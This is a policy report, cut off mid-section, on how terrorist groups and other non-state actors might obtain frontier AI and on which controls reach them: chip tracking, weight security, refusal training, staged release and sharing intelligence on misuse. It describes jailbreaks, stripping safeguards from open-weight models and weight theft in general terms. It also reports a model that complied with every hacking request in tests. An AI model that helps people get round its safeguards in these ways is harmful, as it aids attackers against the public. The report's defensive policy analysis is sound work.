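# How terrorist groups and other non-state actors could obtain advanced AI, and which controls reach them

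## The actors, the routes and the terms

A non-state actor is a person or group acting outside a government, from a lone attacker to an armed group that holds territory. Governments and AI companies worry that such actors could use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, to plan attacks, break into computer systems or develop chemical and biological weapons. Several kinds of control might help prevent this. Companies can check who their customers are and train models to refuse harmful requests. Developers can decide not to publish a model. Governments can restrict exports of the specialised chips that AI runs on. Whether chip export controls are very relevant to terrorism depends on how terrorists would obtain advanced AI, which varies a good deal between individuals and groups.

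### The actors

"Terrorists" is too broad a category to be useful here, and AI companies are often no more precise. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers. OpenAI's policy mentions "terrorists" without describing them further, and four policies describe no attacker. Zhang proposes grading actors by technical skill, knowledge of the weapon or target, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list omits the ability to operate in secret, which matters here because most ways of getting AI involve a company or an accomplice who might notice.

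A lone attacker usually has little money and must do all the work himself, but he has no accomplices who could inform on him. Zhang estimates that the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost at most $75. Lone attackers vary more in skill than in money. One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a radicalised graduate microbiologist with less than $1,000, months to spare and the use of a university laboratory. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, reported in July 2025 that the threat from lone individuals, often young ones, was rising.

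A small cell can divide the labour a little, at the price of more people for the police to watch. Cells are cheap too. Zhang draws on a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Planning times spread much more widely than budgets. In a set of American terrorism cases, about a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to prepare and another quarter took more than nine months. (Only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates, so these are rough figures.)

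An armed group that holds territory can tax people, employ specialists and run a building for years without scrutiny from a landlord. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), reported 383 armed groups of humanitarian concern in more than 60 countries, and 74 million people living under the full control of such groups. Most of these groups have no known interest in frontier AI, but they do have outside contacts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how civil conflicts draw in foreign fighters and how states often arm the non-state side.

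Criminal groups want a quick return on their money. Zhang's example is five people with rented infrastructure, a budget between $50,000 and $1 million, and a time horizon of about a week. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage against AI models, leaves such groups off its list of likely saboteurs because ransomware, data theft or model theft would pay better. Criminal groups may matter most to terrorist access as suppliers, since a gang that steals a model for profit can sell it to people with other motives.

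A group backed by a state may be no more skilled than its peers, but its patron has money, engineers and computing power, so what the group can do depends on what the patron will share. The gap between groups with and without a state sponsor is large. The think tank RAND sorts those who might steal an AI model into five classes: amateurs; a single professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000; crime syndicates and insiders; the routine operations of the world's leading cyber institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. A terrorist group without a sponsor would probably belong to one of the three least capable classes.

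Real groups do not always fit these categories. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo held no territory and had no state backing, yet Zhang estimates that its programme to make the nerve agent sarin cost roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars, about seventy-five times as much as the September 11 attacks. Aum is an outlier, and arguments about non-state actors change a good deal depending on whether the writer has Aum or the forty European plots in mind.

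### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its core is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network influences the next. During training, software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

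Two other activities need far less computing power, or "compute". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Large models still need substantial hardware for inference, and models that work through a problem step by step need more, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a model without repeating the training.

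So it matters who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model someone else runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. Licence terms may forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce. The paper cites an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence prohibited. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

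Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse, and others are in the product around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with an interface, content processing and web access built on models like it. A person who downloads a model's weights gets its trained tendency to refuse, but the filters, the logs and the staff who might close an account stay with the company that operates the service. That person can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing. This report calls an open-weight model that no longer refuses a "stripped model"; some writers say "uncensored" or "abliterated".

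A jailbreak gets a similar result without changing the model. It is an input that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. The model still refuses the next user who makes the same request without a jailbreak.

### The routes

The simplest route is a commercial account, either a chatbot subscription or an API key. It costs perhaps $20 a month and needs no technical skill, and attackers have already used it. The provider sees the requests and may run customer checks to verify who the customer is and what they will use the service for.

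If the model refuses a request, the user can try a jailbreak. This takes some skill, or luck in finding someone else's method, and each attempt leaves a trace with the provider.

Once users download an open-weight model, they no longer need a provider to run it. They can use it privately, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no way of knowing.

Running a downloaded model still requires suitable hardware. Someone who does not own it can rent compute from a cloud company by the hour, for inference or fine-tuning. A company is then involved again, but it may know only that a customer is using its chips.

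Thieves can also steal closed weights from the developer, by breaking in or with an insider's help. They would then have a frontier model without the developer's monitoring and filters. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

Finally, a state could supply a group it sponsors. It might hand over a model's weights, provide hardware, or run the model on its own machines and pass on the answers. The sponsor keeps control of every request only in the last case.

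| Route | What the actor needs | Who is in a position to refuse | Can anyone withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account or API | A device, a means of payment, an identity that passes any customer checks | The developer, or a company reselling the service | Yes, by closing the account; answers already given stay with the user |
| Jailbreak | An account, plus skill or a borrowed method | The developer, through training, filters and monitoring | Yes, by closing the account or repairing the weakness |
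| Open-weight download | An internet connection, and hardware to run the model | The developer before release; afterwards the hosting platform, in part | No; platforms can take a model down, but copies survive |
| Rented compute | Payment, weights to run, the skill to set them up | The cloud company | Yes for the machines, no for the weights |
| Stolen weights | A successful break-in or a willing insider, then hardware | Nobody by consent; the developer's security has to hold | No, short of seizing every copy |
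| Transfer from a state | A sponsor that thinks the gift worth the risk | The sponsor | Only if the sponsor runs the model itself |

The routes in these rows overlap. Jailbreaking a closed model requires an account, so customer checks affect jailbreaking as well as ordinary account access. Downloaded and stolen weights both require hardware, which the actor must own, rent or receive from a sponsor. Rented compute is useless to this actor without a model to run on it. One person can also download a model, remove its safeguards and sell access over the internet. The eventual attacker then needs only an account with that seller, who has no wish to refuse.

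Zhang borrows a distinction from cybersecurity between infrastructure an attacker owns and infrastructure an attacker uses through an intermediary. An intermediary can cut the attacker off. Most of the "yes" entries in the table are cases where an intermediary can do this, and the "no" entries are cases where the actor holds a copy of the weights. Money does not change this pattern much. A lone attacker with a downloaded model on his own computer is harder to cut off than a rich group that depends on a cloud account.

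### Access, uplift and the ability to act

The debate tends to conflate access to a model, uplift from it and the ability to carry out an attack. Access means that the actor can send requests to a model and receive answers. Uplift is what the model adds to what the actor could have done with ordinary public sources. The ability to carry out an attack covers everything else it requires: materials, premises, skilled people, accomplices who keep quiet, and enough time before somebody notices.

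Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do, so it depends on the person as much as on the model. Zhang's graduate microbiologist already knows the biology and would gain little from a model that explains it, but might benefit more from help with planning. A beginner could gain more. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only web search. On tasks that tested biosecurity knowledge, the novices with models were about four times as accurate.

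That is strong evidence of uplift on questions one can answer at a desk, but much weaker evidence about attacks. According to the literature on weapons programmes that Zhang draws on, explicit instructions do not make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Aum Shinrikyo had money and years to prepare, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a competent release of the same agent might have. A knife attacker, by contrast, already has the ability he needs, so uplift would not help him.

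The controls can be grouped by the same distinction. Customer checks, security against theft and decisions not to publish weights target access. Refusal training and filters target uplift by withholding help from people who already have access. Screening of DNA orders, controls on chemicals and ordinary police work target the ability to act, regardless of what help the model has given. If one of these controls fails, an attack does not necessarily follow.

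### Chip controls

Chip controls are export rules that require a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or to let certain users work on them. The United States introduced the main set in October 2022 and has revised it repeatedly since. The rules identify a chip largely by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The United States designed them with states in mind, above all China, and its stated worries were military modernisation, supercomputing and advanced weapons. A country that wants to train frontier models needs tens of thousands of chips, and shipments of that size are hard to hide. A terrorist cell would struggle to buy even one. Zhang gives a price of roughly $40,000 for a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip widely used for AI, which would have taken most or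 all of the budget of nearly every one of those forty European plots. A cell that wanted such a chip would be far more likely to rent one for a few hours, or to settle for a model that needs less computing power.

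## The case for keeping chips, weights and models from terrorists

Some writers want governments to track AI chips to help keep them from terrorists, even though most terrorist cells could not afford one. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. Much of their paper is about deterrence between states, which they expect to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists have no large AI project to sabotage, and the three doubt that anyone can reliably deter them, so they turn to nonproliferation, which means keeping the tools of mass harm out of terrorists' hands.

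### The three levers

To keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, governments already guard fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and restrict trade in the precursors of chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three controls for AI, each modelled on an existing one.

Compute security would treat high-end AI chips like those materials. Governments would know where the chips are and would stop smugglers from moving them to rogue actors. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his post announcing the paper, Hendrycks listed practical measures, including round-the-clock monitoring of data centres with tamper-evident cameras, physical inspections, records of who owns each chip, heavier penalties for breaking export rules, and proof that obsolete chips are out of service. He thinks manufacturers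 could add some security features by updating a chip's firmware, its built-in software, without an expensive redesign.

Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft or leaks, much as governments protect other sensitive information. AI security means building safeguards that detect and block malicious use, in the way that companies that make DNA to order can check requests against known pathogens and refuse dangerous ones.

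Information security guards against theft of model weights, AI security against misuse by someone with a chatbot subscription, and compute security against a group that wants a lot of hardware of its own. None of them does much about a model that its developer has already published, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a red line against releasing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities.

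### Why rivals might cooperate

A country cannot by itself keep AI from terrorists if its rivals are careless with theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will see this, and they point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The United States did not need to trust Russia to see that a stolen warhead would endanger both countries. Hendrycks makes the same argument about chips in his post. He says the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its own fissile material, and powerful states should likewise want each other to keep track of their own chips. His proposal is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from rogue states and non-state actors, not to stop powerful states from getting chips.

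In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would "set up a protocol" to keep non-state actors from obtaining AI models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had also written a joint piece on the subject, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

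All of this concerns models, and the two governments are still opponents on chips. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Before the trip, he had described aims for the dialogue that don't require either side to reveal where its chips are. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a channel for alerts about serious incidents.

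The Nunn–Lugar comparison fails here because Russia already had its uranium and the United States was not trying to take it away, whereas China would have to account for goods that the United States is trying to stop it from buying. An honest inventory might also show which chips had been smuggled. Hendrycks can separate denying chips to terrorists from denying them to China, but current policy doesn't. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the US government is chiefly worried about users in China and a handful of other countries, and restricts sales to several more because it fears the chips would end up with Chinese users. The United States and China do seem to share an interest in denying models to terrorists, but I expect cooperation on chip inventories to be much harder.

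### Terrorist-proof and superpower-proof security

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think AI companies can keep their secrets from a superpower. Hendrycks notes in his post that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. The time and money needed to keep out a determined superpower would also slow American companies down. He considers security level 3 or 4 (SL3 or SL4) enough against non-state actors and insiders, and thinks reaching it matters far more than reaching SL5, the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

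Other sources agree that strong security is difficult to achieve, though they don't always give it the same priority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years, so it argues that work should start early.

Securing models against terrorists is a lower bar and a sensible place to start, but the bar still has to be fairly high. Criminals could sell terrorists a stolen model, so security has to withstand the most capable criminal gangs and bribed employees.

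It also concedes that a superpower might steal the model. Terrorists would then have to get it from that superpower, and their chances would depend on its security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that a state that stole research secrets could keep them from spreading further. This is plausible if the state wants to keep an advantage, but less so if it uses the secrets to build a model and then publishes the weights.

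One commenter on Hendrycks's post doubts that security could settle at a level that stops terrorists but not rival superpowers. He argues that as AI makes it cheaper to rewrite software securely, ordinary security work would end up keeping out both. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Hendrycks's theory of deterrence, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. It would not weaken protection against terrorists, since a laboratory that can resist a superpower can resist them too.

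### The argument for counting chips

Even if the worry is stolen weights and misused chatbots, the best reason to track chips is that they are much easier to keep track of. Weights are a file, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship and plug in, and few companies can make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty based on this fact. The states that produce the latest chips would restrict who gets them, and could require features such as location verification or limits on how many chips can be networked together. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cited estimates that show how concentrated the supply is. The United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while China's Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000.

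Controls on chips can also limit the harm if weights are stolen. If a group steals the weights of a model that is dangerous only when thousands of copies work on a problem at once, it cannot do much with them until it gets enough chips to run those copies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* applies this reasoning to automated AI research, which would probably need both capable weights and chips that nobody is monitoring. Terrorists may not need thousands of chips today, but Feith says that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale", and a system for tracking chips would take years to build. If governments wait for the first dangerous use before they start, millions of chips may already be in places they cannot trace.

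Supporters hope that some controls could be built into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which names terrorists among its concerns, describes hardware that could verify a chip's approximate location and disable the chip unless it could confirm that a trusted landmark was nearby. The paper calls the risks it addresses speculative to varying degrees.

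Scale makes this difficult. A system that tracked 99.9 percent of those 6.89 million chips would still miss nearly 7,000, and a server with eight chips holds only about a millionth of the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses whether inspectors should monitor data centres with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 chips equivalent to an H100. Even the lowest threshold is far beyond an ordinary terrorist cell.

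A well-funded group could buy advanced chips in large numbers. Zhang estimates that Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost $69 million, which would buy about 1,700 H100s at $40,000 each, before paying for a building, electricity or staff. Chip tracking might therefore detect a group like Aum, if its plans needed that much hardware and it bought the chips rather than renting them. Tracking would probably miss all forty of the European plots.

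Chip controls could also affect terrorists who never obtain a controlled chip. If Chinese developers had fewer chips, they might publish less capable open-weight models, and terrorists would have less to download. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, says that these developers rely on smuggled American chips, access to data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It also says the safeguards on Chinese models are consistently weak. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

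Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument. According to baeke.info (2026), a news digest, he opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His first recommendation is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Amodei has a commercial interest, since his company sells closed models that compete with open ones, though he says protection from competition was never his aim. I think this is a better argument for chip controls than the possibility that a terrorist might buy a rack of servers. But the controls would offer delay at most, would do nothing about models already published, and would target China when the compute-security plan needs it as a partner.

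### Where the weapons comparison strains

**Weights are easy to copy.** A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as he likes, whereas stealing enriched uranium deprives the owner of it, and making more requires an enrichment plant. A copied model still needs hardware, but this is a weak limit on any model that runs on an ordinary computer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests models that run only on specific chips, which would strengthen the limit, and models that resist fine-tuning for dangerous purposes. Either would help with future models if engineers could make it work, but neither would affect files people have already downloaded.

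**Most uses of chips are civilian.** Another commenter on Hendrycks's post points out that the harmless and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate than those of nuclear technology, where a country can more easily show that a reactor is civilian. Chemical precursors, which Hendrycks also uses as a comparison, are a closer match. Many have ordinary industrial uses, and governments control them without shutting down the chemical industry. This is a fair reply about chip sales, but it doesn't address rentals. A company that sells a chemical ships it to the buyer, but a cloud company can rent the same chip to many customers without moving it. A location check would find the chip where it should be even while a terrorist was using it. To catch him, someone would have to check the customer or what the chip was doing, which is more intrusive.

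Police can at least try to seize stolen uranium, but publishing a model's weights may be irreversible, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns. The paper therefore favours acting before release, which is why it draws a red line for virology. Amodei supports this reasoning. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*, he accepts that open models also help defenders, but argues that in biology a capable model could help an attacker quickly while defences would take years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* calls for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide which emerging capabilities need scrutiny or limits.

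Such a line requires someone to test models before release. The US government began a voluntary review of AI models in 2026, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The exclusion would cover open models from Meta, where Wang is now chief AI officer. He published an essay on superintelligence on 22 November 2026, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes its subject as the danger of humanity losing control of AI.

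### What has to be true

The case for all three levers depends on several claims about the world:

- Advanced AI gives terrorists substantial help towards attacks they could not otherwise carry out. A third commenter on Hendrycks's post had seen no convincing sign that DeepSeek's published weights had helped them.
- Developers in every leading country keep the most dangerous models closed. One company that publishes a comparable model undoes much of the others' security.
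- Safeguards and account checks on closed models stop most determined users, including those who try jailbreaks.
- Companies can protect weights from criminal gangs and their own employees, even if they cannot protect them from a superpower.
- States that build or steal frontier models do not share them with armed groups.
- The dangerous uses need more computing power than a group can own or rent without attracting attention. If a few consumer graphics cards are enough, the other two levers may still be worth pulling, but counting data-centre chips will not stop the attack.

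## The case for controlling models and their release rather than chips

Some writers would rather control models than chips, through the companies that build models, offer them for download or run them for customers. Writing about American leadership in technology in June 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argued that the policy debate overrates control over chips and neglects the places where people use AI, such as cloud services, APIs and identity systems. Adam Hadley made the fullest version of the argument about terrorism in *CTC Sentinel* in July 2026. He directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of their services.

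### What a model will do, and for whom

Hadley distinguishes a model's capability from its willingness to help a particular user. A model that can reason like a doctoral chemist can also reason about explosives, and that same competence makes it worth building. He expects every frontier model to reach that point. In his view, capability therefore sets the upper limit of the threat, and willingness determines how much of that capability a terrorist can use. Hadley has a stake in this view because he runs a benchmark that measures willingness, but the pilot gives it some support, since around a third of the answers offered real help with weapons or attack planning.

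A model cannot identify its user, and a chemist and an attacker may send it the same words. In the pilot, models were much more likely to help a user who claimed to be a researcher. Better training won't establish who the customer is, but the company that holds the account can at least ask customers to identify themselves.

That company can also switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This was a crude use of export law that harmed lawful users, but it acted directly on the models and took effect abruptly. No government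 could do the same to a model whose weights are on thousands of private disks.

Sceptics reply that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees, but thinks this makes matters worse, because a stripped model on private hardware is all three, and there is no account, no logs and no provider who can withdraw it. He overstates the point a little when he applies it to frontier models, since he also says that the largest open-weight models are too big for home hardware. For now, his argument applies better to smaller models.

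### Hadley's three proposals

Hadley's first proposal is that developers test models for terrorist misuse before release and publish the results. The US government's agreements with the main laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but he knows of no plan to measure systematically how models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism. He would have terrorism specialists write the tests, and would score how readily a model helps separately from how good its help is. A model that complies but answers badly needs a different fix from one that could give useful answers but usually refuses. However, publishing the scores would show attackers which model to try first.

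Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the Trump administration's review would exempt open models, the area that most worries Hadley. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, the scheme asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, although open ones might come under review later if their capabilities jump. MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from duties to reduce risk.

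Hadley's second proposal is that developers try to remove their own safeguards before publishing weights, and report the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is very capable, he would accept a controlled release or none. He says he knows of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI came close in August 2025. Zhang reports that the company assessed the tamper resistance of its gpt-oss models before release, and found the larger one only 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on practical know-how in biology. But that result measures the model's capability, not how much work it would take to make it stop refusing.

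The third proposal would put duties on everyone between the developer and the user, including hosting platforms, cloud companies and inference providers, which run open-weight models on their own machines for paying customers. Hadley thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. Such checks make sense for the largest models, which need servers that somebody has to own, but they would not reach a model that fits on a laptop or a seller in a permissive country. It is also unclear, according to Bengio and colleagues, who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

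Lawfare describes reports in 2026 of a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would depend on where a model was made, so it would not cover an American model whose safeguards had been removed. By November, officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

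### Release in stages

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with most models staying open to everyone. A frontier model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked, much as UK Biobank lets approved scientists use its medical data. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could run experiments without getting the weights. If no tier is safe enough, the developer would keep the model closed.

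The sandbox is a much stronger control than the checked download. Any approved researcher who has a copy of the model can leak it or have it stolen, and one leak is enough to make the model public permanently.

Developers also disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a possible weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. Weapons risk and general capability are not the same thing, but one developer's caution may achieve little if another openly releases a similarly capable model.

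So it matters that Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has now helped to write stricter rules for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Z.AI and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a capability may be tolerable in a model offered through an API but too dangerous in one that can be downloaded. They conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it after altering it. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

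Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, then customers got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations. This delay gives testers time to find problems and puts little burden on the developer. But Tse and colleagues concede that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer use the usual tools for a yellow-zone model, such as customer checks and filters. Staging protects people after that point only if a bad result at an earlier stage can block publication of the weights, and under a voluntary framework the developer decides whether to block its own product.

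De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests that developers publish most of a model and keep the components most useful for hacking behind a licence or customer checks. He calls this technically challenging. If it worked, it would be better than any of the tiers, because ordinary users would lose almost nothing.

### Sharing intelligence about terrorist users

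Someone banned by one company can open an account with another. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) wants developers to share what they know about terrorist users and their methods. Heath, who consults for OpenAI and Anthropic as a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it), notes that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists among the people who might seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

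Technology companies already cooperate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. Hashes help platforms spot copies of known videos, but not newly generated ones or conversations in which someone asks a chatbot to plan an attack. Heath proposes a pipeline, perhaps inside GIFCT, to which companies and governments would send jailbreak patterns and other signs of misuse. Analysts would check the reports and pass their findings back to members. He takes the idea from information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in an industry warn each other of threats.

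A contributor to War on the Rocks makes a related case that governments should share national-security intelligence with frontier developers. A developer may not know who sent a worrying request, and a security service that knows the sender may never see the request.

All this depends on somebody seeing the request. Pooled intelligence could make commercial accounts considerably harder for terrorists to use, but it would not catch anyone who runs a model at home, and it might push more careful terrorists towards downloaded models. Heath's scheme would also move sensitive reports about people, many of them innocent, between companies and governments, so its checking stage would have to be good.

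### The case for publishing weights

Most defenders of open release accept that it has dangers. Their main recent statement is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when more people run open models signed the letter, but so did OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed.

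ComplexDiscovery traces the idea of marginal risk to a December 2023 brief by Rishi Bommasani and others at Stanford. They wanted policymakers to ask how much danger an open release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and existing technology such as web search. This is a good test of whether to withhold a model. If a terrorist can already download an equally capable one, withholding another protects nobody and inconveniences researchers and businesses.

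Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, because developers can count it among the models already available. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound in this way. Hypothetically, if a test allowed each release to raise a risk by 5 percent, ten releases could all pass and together raise it by 63 percent.

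The signatories also argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Tse and colleagues say those models should be open because security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and testers can attack them using the methods a real adversary would. They add that some safety research requires the weights. The International Center for Law & Economics favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

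This argument is strongest for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei doubts that it applies to biology. Like the letter's signatories, he opposes a ban, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests should be used to determine whether open models are more dangerous. Hadley, too, calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field. The disagreement is narrower than the summer's dispute over bans suggested.

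Most governments and universities will never train a frontier model, as Just Security points out, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. If American developers stopped publishing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights. Terrorists could download Chinese models too, so if the United States banned open releases, it might lose its influence over open models without much reducing terrorists' access.

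That objection is strong against one country acting alone but weak against a common standard. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would join because biological weapons threaten it too. The Manhattan Institute would start in the United States by exempting laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of models good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

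### What each side has to show

Neither side has the evidence it needs yet. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how well safeguards on open-weight models will work and how much more risk these models pose than closed ones.

People who want tighter control over release have to show that a new model would give terrorists something they can't get from models already available to download. They also have to show that test scores predict how a model behaves outside the test, where users can keep rephrasing a question. And they need enough developers, including those in China, to follow the same rule.

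Advocates of open release should measure added risk on an altered version of the model, because a competent attacker would use one. They should compare that version with what was available on some fixed date as well as with the latest rival, because a baseline that includes only the latest rival rises with each release. They also need evidence, for each kind of attack, that openness helps defenders.

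While the evidence is this thin, publishing a model too early is a worse mistake than publishing it too late, because a published model cannot be taken back. A delay does some harm to research and to the developer's business, but the developer can end it at any time. For the most capable models, this favours staged release with outside testers who have the power to stop it.

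## The case that denial is temporary, or that AI adds little to terrorism

Some writers who take AI-assisted terrorism seriously think controls on chips, weights or models can only delay the spread of dangerous models, so they care most about how governments use the extra time. Others doubt that AI will change terrorism much, whoever gets it. These doubts have different implications, though people often confuse them because both count against strict controls. If dangerous models are bound to spread, governments should hurry to build defences, but if the models will make little difference, ordinary police work may be a better use of the money.

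### Fixed targets and moving ones

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replies to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of their premises, including that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that existing defences would not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep capable models from spreading.

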